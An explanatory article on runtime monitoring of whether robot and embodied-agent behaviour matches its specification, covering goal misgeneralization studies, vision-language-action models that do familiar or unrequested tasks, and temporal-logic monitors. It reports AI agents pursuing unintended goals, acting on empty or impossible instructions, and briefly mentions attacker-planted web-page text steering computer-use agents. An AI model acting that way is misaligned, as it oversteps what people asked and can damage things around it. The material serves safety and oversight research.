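# Runtime monitoring of goal consistency in embodied AI agents

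## What does it mean for a robot's goal to match its specification?

Runtime monitoring of goal consistency means checking, while a robot works, whether its behaviour serves the goal that people gave it. It is a part of robot safety that draws on machine learning, AI alignment research, and runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks a system's current execution against a formal property. Robot safety has traditionally dealt with physical hazards such as collisions, falls and excessive force, but a robot can avoid all of these and still do the wrong job. This has become a practical concern now that robots take instructions in ordinary language and large neural networks turn those instructions into movement.

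The robots here are embodied agents, which are AI systems that sense and act through a robot body in the physical world or a simulation of it.

### A vial and two bins

A robot's specification is the explicit statement, in words, logic or code, of what it must achieve and must not do. Suppose a technician instructs a robot arm to put a vial in the left bin and never in the right one. This instruction could serve as the specification as it stands, but a careful engineer would spell out that the vial must be in the left bin at the end of the task and must not be in the right bin at any point along the way.

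The policy is the program that chooses the arm's movements. At each step it takes in camera images and joint readings and outputs an action, typically a small shift of the gripper or a command to open or close it. In many recent systems the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a language instruction into robot actions. VLAs often output a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, before they process the next image. One complete attempt at the task is called a rollout, or an episode in some papers. The runtime monitor observes the running system and gives verdicts on whether a stated property holds, while the policy continues to choose the movements.

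The pursued goal is the outcome that best explains what the robot is doing, regardless of its instructions. Goal consistency is agreement between the pursued goal and the specification during execution. If the arm carries the vial smoothly to the right-hand bin, that is a goal deviation, meaning competent behaviour directed at an outcome that the specification does not ask for or, as here, forbids. A capability failure is a failure to achieve the correct goal, as when the arm heads for the left-hand bin but the vial slips out of the gripper. Either may lose the vial, but they call for different responses. A second try may well fix a slipped grip, but an arm heading for the wrong bin would deliver another vial there.

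### Where the agreement can break

A mismatch can arise at any of several steps between what the technician has in mind and where the vial ends up. The technician's sentence may omit something they meant, for instance that only capped vials belong in the left bin. A monitor that compares behaviour with the sentence will then accept an uncapped vial there, because the error is in the specification itself. The robot's plan may also not match the specification. The word "never" is a known source of such errors, since OpenVLA, a widely used open-source VLA, is insensitive to negation. The actions may then depart from the plan, or they may follow it and still not produce the intended outcome.

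*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) names three kinds of misalignment in the middle of this chain. Reasoning misalignment is a fault in the robot's internal plan or rationale, and it can exist before the robot moves. In the paper's example, a robot works out how to turn off a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. Action misalignment is a fault in the executed movement when the plan looks correct, as when a robot picks up a bag of chips as planned but crushes the chips. Reasoning-action misalignment is a disagreement between the robot's reasoning and its behaviour. The robot may produce a sensible plan and then act against it, or do the right thing for the wrong reasons.

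A robot at the bench would show reasoning-action misalignment if its written plan was to use the left bin but its arm moved toward the right one. A monitor that reads only the plan would miss this. Correct behaviour for the wrong reasons is even harder to detect, because the plan and the movement can both pass their checks, and the problem appears only when circumstances change.

Sinha and colleagues define alignment by whether a stakeholder thinks the robot *should* do something, not whether it *could*. Their taxonomy rests on argument and imagined cases, and the two questions are sometimes hard to separate, as with the crushed chips. The controller may have been unable to grip more gently. If the specification includes keeping the chips whole, the robot violated it either way, but it is a stretch to say that crushing them was its goal.

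### A failed action can still be consistent

A monitor that raised an alarm at every clumsy movement would be useless, so the definition of consistency has to allow for clumsiness. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives a good definition from outside robotics, written for computer-use agents, which are programs that operate a computer through its graphical interface. It counts an action as aligned if the agent takes it to serve the user's instruction rather than another directive, such as text an attacker has planted on a web page; it has no unauthorised or undesired consequences; and it can reasonably be read as contributing, directly or indirectly, to the user's task. Under this definition, an inefficient, exploratory or unsuccessful action can still be aligned if it is a genuine attempt.

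In the bench example, an arm's goal still matches its specification by this standard if the arm first moves a beaker out of the way, takes a longer route, or closes its gripper on air and tries again. The goal does not match if the arm goes to the right bin because someone stuck a label there reading "vials here".

People can apply the test with good agreement. Three annotators independently labelled the 2,264 steps in Ning and colleagues' benchmark and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The steps were computer actions, though, and another annotator had already filtered out the uninformative ones. A click on "Delete" has a fairly plain meaning, but a robot action is a shift of a few centimetres, and early in a reach the same shift may be consistent with reaching for either bin.

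The condition on consequences also needs care, because read literally it makes dropping a vial a misaligned action, since nobody wanted broken glass. For robots, it seems better to use "deviation" only for outcomes the behaviour was directed at, and to call the dropped vial a capability failure. A dropped vial may still warrant an alarm, but a different one from the alarm for a deviation.

### The coin and the bad guide

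In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Experiments in this field have distinguished agents that fail at the intended goal from agents that competently pursue a different one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed it randomly, the agent got through the levels as competently as before but generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

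Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that the system takes. One treats the system as an agent acting to raise some reward function *R*, the other as a "device" that merely runs a fixed rule *d*. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over the candidates with prior weights η:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

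Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent explanation gives the higher probability on average but the system earns little of the reward its designers intended. The same terms also rank the possible goals. After seeing the path $\tau$, the weight of each goal *R* is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, which is close to a formula for the goal the system is pursuing.

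Several goals can fit the same path, which makes it hard to tell which one an agent is pursuing. Both "go right" and "go to the tall wall" explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments to favour the first. They also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a single agent that shows both a goal deviation and a capability failure. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order in a 3D world full of obstacles. During training, an expert bot visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and accumulated negative reward, even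 though it could observe its own past reward. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

Getting stuck hurt the score much less than following the bad guide, which led to a heavily negative score. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this world.

Shah and colleagues define behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well. They do not assume that the system represents the goal internally or desires it. They also require that the system be capable of the *intended* goal in the new setting, and otherwise call the result a capability failure. The reward was correct in both experiments, so a correct specification did not by itself produce a correct goal.

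### The same fault in robot policies

Those experiments are four years old and took place in game-like worlds. Researchers have since found much the same pattern in robot policies, which mostly learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Most of this evidence also comes from simulation, much of it from a single benchmark of manipulation tasks called LIBERO. The few tests on physical robots have been small.

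In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) placed VLAs in LIBERO scenes where they had learned one task and asked for a different, feasible one. π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, completed the requested task in 13.2% of attempts and the familiar task in 60.9%. Such failures could reflect a wrong goal or a lack of skill, and a second test partly separates the two. In one group of scenes, the researchers removed the object that belonged to the familiar task and gave the same instructions again. Averaged over three VLAs, success doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. This suggests that a good share of the failures came from the VLAs' tendency to do the familiar task, though with success still at only 40%, many also came from a lack of skill.

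They also ran a test similar to the vial and bins example on a real Franka arm. Three identical white cups stood in the middle, on the left and on the right. The training data held 20 demonstrations for the middle cup and one for each of the others, an imbalance the researchers chose to mimic practice. When instructed to go for the left cup, the gripper touched it in two of ten trials. For the right cup, it did so in three of ten.

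*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an even stronger effect in six real-world scenes. When only the object's name in the instruction was changed, π0.5 picked up the originally named object in 74.2% of trials and the newly named one in 5.8%. For GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%. Both models still encoded the new name, since a simple classifier could recover it from their internal state almost perfectly.

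VLAs do not always disregard language. In LIBERO-Goal, one part of the benchmark, ten tasks share the same kitchen scene, so the image does not reveal the task. When Xie and Alanwar (2026) swapped in another task's instruction in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, completed that task in 97% of episodes. The difference probably lies in the training data. If a scene always comes with the same task, a network can score well without using the words, much as the CoinRun agent could score well without the coin. An arm whose demonstrations on the laboratory bench all ended at the right bin could develop the same fault.

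### Movement without an instruction

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (October 2026) tested what a robot does when nobody has asked it to do anything. They ran six checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) from five model families in LIBERO-Goal, using 200 starting states. For each state they kept the objects, fixtures and random seeds fixed and changed only the text of the instruction, which was the original sentence, an empty string, "do something" or "xxx". On some checkpoints they also tried another task's instruction, a request for an object not in the scene, and a request for an impossible act such as "eat the cream cheese".

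Each episode had one of four outcomes: the robot completed a task (any of the ten, not only the requested one), touched something without completing a task, moved at least 5 cm without touching anything, or did not start. When the text contains no task that the robot can do, not starting is the only correct outcome.

With an empty instruction, the robot moved in every episode for all six checkpoints. Five of them completed a task that nobody had specified in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. SmolVLA did so in only 2.5%, but its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes. The usual score misses this behavior because it counts only the task that belongs to the starting state. One GR00T checkpoint completed at least one task in 63.0% of empty-instruction episodes, but completed the task that belonged to the starting state in only 6.5%.

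The instruction still affected which task the robot did. When told to do another task in the scene, the two GR00T checkpoints completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes. When told to do something impossible, they never held still, and they completed some feasible task instead in 61.0% and 73.0% of episodes. Jang and colleagues conclude that language selects the task but does not control whether the robot starts moving, though this rests on two checkpoints with the same architecture. Their explanation is that every training example pairs an input with a demonstrated movement, and some data pipelines delete the moments when the robot stands still, so the training data never includes a case where the robot should wait.

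The first of three remedies tested was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. It didn't stop any of the six checkpoints from performing unrequested tasks, and in three of them it increased the number of such tasks. SmolVLA's success rate on normal instructions also fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.

The next remedy was a gate outside the policy. At the start of an episode, the gate requests two action chunks from the policy, one for the given instruction and one for an empty string, and measures the distance between them. If the distance is no larger than the usual random variation in the policy's output, the gate treats the instruction as having made no difference and holds the arm still. This worked for five checkpoints but failed for π0.5, where the gate held the arm still on 22.0% of real instructions and let 34.0% of the "xxx" episodes through.

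| Checkpoint | Requested task completed, normal instruction | Some task completed, empty instruction | No start on empty, "do something" and "xxx", with gate | Requested task completed, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA's version) | 96.0% | 43.5% | 99.0–100% | 97.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 (fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues) | 92.5% | 63.0% | 98.5–100% | 91.5% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 66.0–100% | 73.5% |
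| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 96.0–100% | 95.5% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 100% | 87.5% |

The gate decides once, and nothing afterward checks whether the motion is still the requested one. Simply keeping the gate running would not solve this, because partway through a task the robot's next few movements are nearly the same whatever the instruction. In the GR00T checkpoint that Jang and colleagues had fine-tuned, 11.1% of pairs of *different* real instructions produced chunks of movements too similar to tell apart on the first image. By step 75, when the robot had already touched an object in most episodes, the figure was 94.6%. This makes it hard for any monitor to infer the goal from a single chunk partway through a task.

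The last remedy was further training in which 15% of the examples paired an empty, neutral or random instruction with "hold still" as the correct action. The retrained policies completed no tasks in 1,800 episodes with such instructions. But the arm often drifted, and how often depended on the random seed of the training run. Depending on the instruction, the policy from one of the three runs held still in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, while the policy from another did so in only 1.0% to 57.0%.

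Blocking all movement when the command is empty would handle only the empty string, because "do something" and "xxx" led to about as many unrequested tasks. Jang and colleagues write that the presence of a command is not evidence of intent. They tested in one simulated kitchen with no hazardous tasks and did not measure harm.

### Instructions that do not fit the scene

Further training also failed to fix instruction-scene mismatch, in which the instruction names an object that is not there. The retrained policies started every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes. This mismatch is probably closer to everyday error than an empty string is. For example, the technician may ask for the vial after a colleague has taken it away, and the arm picks up something else.

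In *Leap-VLA*, a paper from the car maker Leapmotor, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on instructions that did not match the scene. Before this training, the policy kept manipulating the scene in essentially every mismatched rollout, though this is an impression from watching rollouts, not a measured rate. To create the training episodes, they paired LIBERO scenes with instructions from other parts of the benchmark, kept the pairs in which a named object was missing, and set the correct action to zero. After training on 240 such episodes, the robot moved less, but about 41% of video frames still showed movement. That figure fell to 0% when they added feasible instructions in the same scenes and trained the model on short written rationales that included a description of what was in view. The policy still succeeded in 20 out of 20 feasible trials. Movement between video frames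 is a rough measure of interference with the scene, and the test covers only one model family on one benchmark.

Yang and colleagues also trained a verdict component to block execution when the instruction and the scene disagree, which makes it a small goal monitor. The first version blocked every rollout, including the feasible ones. All the mismatched examples in its training data came from one set of scenes and all the matched ones from elsewhere, so it had learned to recognise the scene instead of the mismatch. This is the same mistake as in CoinRun, but in the monitor. Yang and colleagues then mixed feasible instructions into the same scenes and reduced the weight of the rationales in training. After these changes, the component blocked 166 of 180 mismatched episodes and let all 20 feasible ones through.

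## How does a written specification become a runtime monitor?

Yang and colleagues' verdict component had to learn from examples what a mismatch looks like, and its first version learned something else. In runtime verification, an engineer instead writes the property as a logical formula, and a fixed procedure turns the formula into a monitor, so the property does not depend on training data.

An engineer first defines propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each moment and can be checked with the robot's sensors, such as "the vial is in the left bin". The engineer combines them into a formula, and a program compiles the formula into a small state machine. While the robot runs, the state machine reads the execution trace, a step-by-step record of which propositions hold, and outputs a verdict after each step.

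*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, contrasts runtime verification with model checking, which checks every possible execution in advance and needs a precise model of the system. Runtime verification checks only the current execution, so it also works on a black box. This suits VLAs because nobody has a usable model of everything a VLA might do. However, a run without violations doesn't prove that the next run will have none.

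### Writing the specification in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". A trace *w* is a sequence of steps, each with the set of propositions that hold at that step. The formula **X**φ means that φ holds at the next step. The formula φ **U** ψ, "φ until ψ", means that ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that:

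$$w,i\models\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi\iff \exists k\ge i:\; w,k\models\psi\ \text{ and }\ w,l\models\varphi\ \text{ for all } i\le l<k$$

In practice, specifications mostly use two abbreviations. **F**φ, "eventually φ", is short for *true* **U** φ, and **G**φ, "always φ", is short for ¬**F**¬φ.

The propositions *left* and *right* are true when the vial is in the left bin and the right bin, respectively. A first attempt at the technician's instruction is **F** *left* ∧ **G** ¬*right*, which requires the vial to be in the left bin at some point and never in the right bin. This is slightly wrong because an arm that puts the vial in the left bin and then takes it out again still satisfies the formula. A stricter version, **F** **G** *left*, requires the vial to eventually stay in the left bin for good, but it has its own problem, discussed below.

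### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, while a monitor only ever has the finite beginning of one. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. For a trace *u* observed so far:

$$[u\models\varphi]=\begin{cases}\text{satisfied} & \text{if every continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi\\ \text{violated} & \text{if no continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi\\ \text{inconclusive} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

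A monitor for "eventually the vial is in the left bin" can never output "violated", because however long the arm has taken, the run could still continue in a way that puts the vial in the bin. This holds even if the vial has shattered, because the formula doesn't rule out the pieces reassembling.

With a deadline, the monitor can report a violation. If the vial has to reach the left bin within 30 seconds and hasn't arrived, the run could still meet the specification until second 30, but not afterwards. The verdict can therefore turn to "violated" only at second 30, even if the arm dropped the vial into the right bin at second 5 and has not moved since.

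"Never release the vial over the right bin" behaves in the opposite way. Once the gripper opens there, no later action can undo the violation, so the monitor returns "violated" at that step. By then, the vial is already falling. To raise the alarm earlier, an engineer has to write the formula about an event before the harm, such as "never carry the vial into the space above the right bin". The monitor will then also raise an alarm when the arm is only passing over that bin on a roundabout route to the left one.

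| Requirement | Formula | Earliest "satisfied" | Earliest "violated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually in the left bin | **F** *left* | On arrival | Never |
| In the left bin within 30 s | **F**₍₀,₃₀₎ *left* | On arrival | At second 30 |
| Never release over the right bin | **G** ¬(*release* ∧ *over_right*) | Never | At the release |
| No release until over the left bin | ¬*release* **U** *over_left* | On reaching the left bin | At an early release |
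| Every request eventually leads to a delivery | **G**(*request* → **F** *delivery*) | Never | Never |

A monitor can reach a verdict just because time has passed, without any new event. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025) show this in *Time for Timed Monitorability* with a formula that also fits the bench. Suppose the vial must reach the left bin within 10 seconds and stay out of the right one for 20. If it reaches the left bin at second 3, the verdict at second 4 is still inconclusive. If it then enters the right bin at second 12, the verdict becomes "violated". If nothing more happens, the verdict becomes "satisfied" once the 20 seconds are over. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, had to wait eight seconds before switching between its X-ray and electron modes, and Grosen and colleagues suggest that a monitor for this rule might have saved lives.

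### Compiling the formula

Bauer and colleagues' procedure begins with two automata, machines that change state as they read the trace. One accepts the traces that satisfy the formula, and the other accepts those that satisfy its negation. For each state, the program checks in advance whether any continuation from that state would be accepted. The verdict is "violated" when none of the states the formula's automaton could be in has such a continuation, and "satisfied" when the same is true of the negation's automaton. The program then merges the two automata into one and reduces it to the smallest number of states. The resulting monitor gives each verdict as soon as the observations justify it.

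The finished monitor for "no release until over the left bin" has three states. It starts in an inconclusive state and stays there while the gripper is closed and away from the left bin. It moves to "violated" if the gripper releases the object anywhere else, and to "satisfied" when the gripper reaches the left bin. It never leaves either of these two states. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that definitive verdicts are permanent in general.

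A permanent verdict can mislead an engineer. If an arm passes over the left bin, continues to the right bin and releases the vial there, it has satisfied this formula, because the requirement ended when the arm reached the left bin. A monitor compiled correctly from the formula therefore misses the error. The engineer needed **G**(*release* → *over_left*), which applies to every release.

In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but this seems to matter little in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors from a published collection of specification patterns drawn from real software projects, and the monitors had about as many states as the formulas had symbols.

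### Requirements that no monitor can settle

A bigger problem in the same experiment was that 43 of the collection's 97 usable formulas (44%) compiled to a machine with a single state that always outputs "inconclusive", because no finite observation could satisfy or violate them. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) starts from this result and proposes a different semantics so that more formulas can be usefully monitored.

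A finite trace, or prefix, is good if every continuation satisfies the formula and bad if none does. It is ugly if no finite extension of it is good or bad. Bauer and colleagues define a formula as monitorable if it has no ugly prefix, so that a definitive verdict always remains possible. Grosen and colleagues call this strong monitorability, and call a formula weakly monitorable if at least some prefix leads to a definitive verdict. Usage varies, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) calls the meaning of the word "a murky question".

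A standing order such as "whenever someone requests a vial, eventually deliver it" fails even the weak test. The agent might still answer a request that has waited an hour, and an agent that has answered every request so far might never answer the next one. **F** **G** *left*, the stricter version of the bench instruction, fails for the same reason: a vial now in the left bin could leave it later, and a vial elsewhere could still arrive and stay. By contrast, "eventually in the left bin" is monitorable because a monitor can at least confirm success.

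For a robot the repair is usually simple, because its tasks end. The engineer can add a deadline, or can add a proposition *done* that becomes true when the robot reports that the task is finished, and require **G**(*done* → *left*). An arm that stops with the vial in the wrong place violates this formula as soon as it reports completion. If the arm never reports completion, only a deadline can catch the failure.

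### Distances, deadlines and the robustness value

True and false are a coarse description of a moving arm. Signal temporal logic (STL) works on measured quantities such as positions and speeds. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, and its operators carry time intervals, so **F**₍₀,₃₀₎ means "at some time in the next 30 seconds". STL also comes with a robustness value ρ, which measures by how much a signal *w* satisfies a formula at time *t* (positive) or violates it (negative):

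$$\begin{aligned}\rho(f(x)>c,\,w,\,t)&=f(x(t))-c\\ \rho(\neg\varphi,w,t)&=-\rho(\varphi,w,t)\\ \rho(\varphi\vee\psi,w,t)&=\max\big(\rho(\varphi,w,t),\,\rho(\psi,w,t)\big)\\ \rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi,w,t)&=\min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,w,t')\\ \rho(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi,w,t)&=\max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,w,t')\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the gripper must always stay at least 0.30 m from a heater on the bench. The sensors measure distances of 0.52, 0.41 and 0.34 m. Subtracting 0.30 gives margins of 0.22, 0.11 and 0.04 m, and since "always" takes the minimum, the robustness so far is 0.04 m. Later measurements can lower this value but never raise it. If the distance sensor can be off by 0.05 m, the gripper may have already broken the requirement, which a monitor that reported only "no violation" would not show.

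For "eventually", the monitor takes the highest value so far. If the gripper has to come within 0.05 m of the left bin's centre, distances of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.20 m give values of −0.55, −0.30 and −0.15 m, so the current value is −0.15 m. Before the deadline, a negative value does not yet count as a violation, and its rise shows progress. If the arm were heading for the right bin instead, the value would stay at −0.55 m.

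Engineers can generate STL monitors automatically with RTAMT (Real-Time Analog Monitoring Tool), an open-source library that also connects the monitors to the Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) explain in *RTAMT* that the library handles a formula about the future by computing how far ahead it reaches, rewriting it in terms of the past, and delaying evaluation until that much time has passed. "A request leads to a grant within 5 seconds" becomes "if there was a request 5 seconds ago, there has been a grant since". A formula that combines an immediate prohibition with a 30-second deadline has no final value until 30 seconds have passed, so the prohibition should have its own monitor.

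The computation is fast. In *RTAMT*, Ničković and Yamaguchi (2020) timed a single update for an "always" formula over the last *k* samples on a laptop. With *k* = 1,000, it took 0.2 ms in C++ and 0.85 ms in Python. A robot that runs at 20 steps a second has 50 ms per step, and a 30-second window holds only 600 samples. Python became far too slow only at a million samples, where one update took 72 seconds, compared with 46 ms in C++.

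Yamaguchi and colleagues also address the problem of vacuous satisfaction. A rule of the form "if there is a request, grant it" holds trivially when no request arrives. They separate a system's inputs from its outputs and compute how far the inputs alone determine the result. The robots that Jang and colleagues tested completed tasks even when the instruction was empty. Such a robot would still satisfy the rule "if the technician names a vial, it goes in the left bin", because no vial was named. The specification also needs a rule that the arm stays still when there is no instruction.

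### Judging likely continuations

A three-valued monitor accounts for every logically possible continuation, including physically absurd ones. At second 29, with the vial two metres from the left bin, it still outputs "inconclusive" because the logic allows the vial to jump. Grosen and colleagues improve on this slightly by attaching to each inconclusive verdict the minimum time before a definitive one is possible. If the vial has to be in the left bin between seconds 20 and 30, for example, there is no point in querying the monitor before second 20. They prove that a program can compute this time when a deterministic timed automaton, a machine with clocks and only one possible move at each step, describes the property. However, the minimum time doesn't indicate which verdict is likely.

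Predictive monitoring uses likelihood. A model, often a neural network trained on past runs, forecasts the next few seconds of the trace, and the monitor evaluates the formula on the observed part and the forecast together. In the heater example, suppose the model forecasts a closest approach of 0.33 m. The predicted robustness is then 0.03 m, but this is not reassuring because forecasts are inexact.

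The conformal version allows a margin for forecast error. The engineer takes past rollouts that the model was not trained on and records how much the predicted robustness exceeded the real one in each. Suppose the excess was at most 0.05 m in 95% of them, after a small correction for the finite number of rollouts. The monitor subtracts this margin from the predicted robustness of 0.03 m, which gives −0.02 m. Because the result is negative, the monitor cannot guarantee that the gripper will keep its distance, and it can raise a warning even though every measurement so far has been acceptable. If the result had been positive, the formula would have held with a probability of at least 95% on average over rollouts, though not necessarily in each situation.

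Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only if new rollouts resemble the ones used for calibration. A forecasting model trained on runs that ended at the left bin will tend to forecast the left bin, and the calibration is least informative when the robot is about to do something else. The guarantee is more reliable for ordinary variation, such as how wide the arm swings near the heater.

### Monitoring what a plan takes for granted

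When a robot follows an explicit plan, a monitor can also check the plan's assumptions about the world, which can become false after planning ends.

*Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs* (De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski, 1998) defines a monitor in the situation calculus, a formal language that represents each state of the world by the history of actions that led to it. After every step of the robot's program, the monitor compares the robot's model with the world. If an outside event has changed something, the monitor checks whether the rest of the program would still succeed. If so, the robot continues. Otherwise, the monitor searches for the shortest sequence of extra actions that would make the rest of the program succeed, and inserts it before the remaining steps.

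In a simulated demonstration, a robot stacks lettered blocks to spell "rome" or "paris" while someone else interferes. The first interference covers some of the blocks but leaves enough free, so the monitor does nothing. The second covers the last free "o", and the monitor inserts one move to clear an "o". The third piles three blocks on the "o" that the robot needs, and the monitor inserts three moves. The program ends by testing whether the goal has been met, so a repaired program cannot finish successfully with the wrong tower.

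The relevance test is the most useful idea here for goal consistency. The monitor intervenes only when a discrepancy between the world and the model endangers the goal, so it can tolerate an arm that moves clumsily but pursues the right goal. The method also has a limitation that its designers acknowledge: the recovery procedure treats every relevant event as harmful, so it would keep working even if someone else had just finished the tower.

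De Giacomo and colleagues also assume that all discrepancies come from outside the robot and that the robot observes every outside action. They concede that the second assumption fails when Fido eats the sandwich, because nobody sees him eat it, only that the sandwich is gone. They propose inferring fictitious actions to account for such changes. The first assumption is the bigger obstacle for a VLA, because the policy itself may depart from the plan.

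*RVPLAN*, by Ferrando and Cardoso, uses temporal logic to automate part of this process. It starts from the preconditions that a planner attaches to each action. In its example, a rover inspects tanks of radioactive material on a grid. The preconditions for moving right include that the next cell is empty and free of high radiation. The tool turns each precondition into a formula about the past. The formula for the empty cell requires that whenever the rover moves right, the cell was earlier observed to be empty and has not been observed to be occupied since. If radiation has spread since the plan was made, the monitor reports a violated assumption.

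Translation took less than a tenth of a second in tests. A monitor for one specific plan was quicker to build than a general monitor for all possible actions when the plan had up to about 70 actions, but the general monitor was quicker to build for longer plans.

RVPLAN checks the preconditions of actions but not their effects. Ferrando and Cardoso argue that the effects of one action are mostly the preconditions of the next, which is reasonable for the middle of a plan. But no action follows the last one, so RVPLAN would not check its effect, which is the goal. On the bench, the monitor would confirm that the arm held the vial and that the left bin had room, but miss the vial landing on the right. The method also needs named actions such as "move right", whereas a VLA outputs small shifts of the gripper.

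### From camera images to propositions

All of these monitors depend on correct truth values for their propositions. This is the approach's weakest point, because a real robot has to compute *left*, *holding* and *release* from pixels.

In simulation, a monitor can read the facts it needs directly instead of estimating them from sensor data. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark that applies temporal-logic safety monitors to robot manipulation, takes its propositions from the simulator's internal state, including every contact between objects and the exact position and speed of each body. The robot's policy never has access to this information, and a monitor on a physical robot would not either. These results show how well the formulas work when perception is perfect.

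A physical robot needs a classifier or a hand-built detector to check whether "the gripper is holding the vial" is true. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that each of these modules introduces its own errors and works only in some settings. They add that each new word in the specification, such as "dropping", may need another module.

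A detector's small error rate adds up over many frames. Suppose a detector for "over the right bin" is wrong in one frame out of a thousand, with independent errors. Over 30 seconds at 20 frames a second, the chance of at least one false detection is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. With an "always" formula, one false detection causes a permanent verdict of "violated". Real errors tend to come in clusters, so the true figure would differ. An engineer can require several detections in a row, but this delays every genuine alarm and won't filter out a false detection that lasts a whole second because of a reflection.

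Kapoor and colleagues propose to do without named detectors. Their embedding temporal logic uses a pretrained vision network that turns each image into a list of numbers, an embedding, such that similar scenes tend to lie close together. The engineer supplies reference images of a situation, and the proposition counts as true when the current image lies within a threshold distance ε of the nearest one:

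$$\min_{z_g\in Z_{\text{target}}} d(z_t,z_g)\le\varepsilon$$

The usual temporal operators then apply. In the worked example, the specification is that the object is never grasped, the reference images show it ungrasped, and the threshold ε is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the fourth value exceeds the threshold, and in that frame the gripper has grasped the object.

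Kapoor and colleagues calibrate the threshold with conformal prediction and report strong agreement with monitors that use the true state in several manipulation environments. But the gap between "not grasped" and "grasped" in this example is only 0.024, and that number has no physical meaning, unlike a distance of 4 cm from a heater. They also warn that closeness between embeddings may not follow the logical distinctions a monitor depends on. This is a concern for the bench, because two photographs of the same arm holding the same vial, one over each bin, may have very similar embeddings in a general-purpose network, even though the specification depends entirely on which bin the vial is over.

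### Letting a language model write the monitor

Few technicians write temporal logic, so researchers have built tools to translate English into it. *STeP* (2026), which uses STL to give precise task specifications to vision-language models, cites several that produce STL, including DeepSTL (2022) and NL2STL, which builds on the language model Llama 2. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) gives a VLA its task as a temporal-logic formula over propositions such as *on(a, b)*, instead of a sentence. A monitor could then use the same formula, which would remove one translation step, though someone would still have to write the formula.

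Accuracy is hard to define for such translators, because a formula can differ from the reference answer in every symbol and still be equivalent, while changing a single symbol can reverse its meaning. Experts make one-symbol errors too. In one of Ničković and Yamaguchi's two robot case studies, two robots must never come closer to each other than a minimum distance, but the printed formula requires the distance to be always *less* than *d*, which would raise an alarm whenever the robots were safely apart. This is presumably a slip in a simplified example. On a real robot, engineers could find the error within minutes by running the formula on a few recorded traces with known verdicts, and the same test would work for a machine translation.

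*Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su et al., 2024) has a vision-language model write the monitor as a program, without using formal logic. GPT-4o receives the instruction and images from two depth cameras, then derives the next subgoal and its constraints. For "move the pan with the bread to the stove", the bread must stay in the pan and the pan must stay level during the move, and the pan must be above the stove at the end. A segmentation network trained on about 219,000 images finds the relevant parts and reduces them to a few points in 3D.

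GPT-4o then writes a short program that does arithmetic on these points, for example to check that the pan tilts by no more than 15°. A point-tracking network follows the points while the program runs, without further calls to the slow language model. When a constraint fails, the robot halts at once, and the program returns a sentence giving the reason, which GPT-4o uses to plan again. The monitor can prevent some failures as well as detect them, since checking the tilt can stop the robot before the bread falls out.

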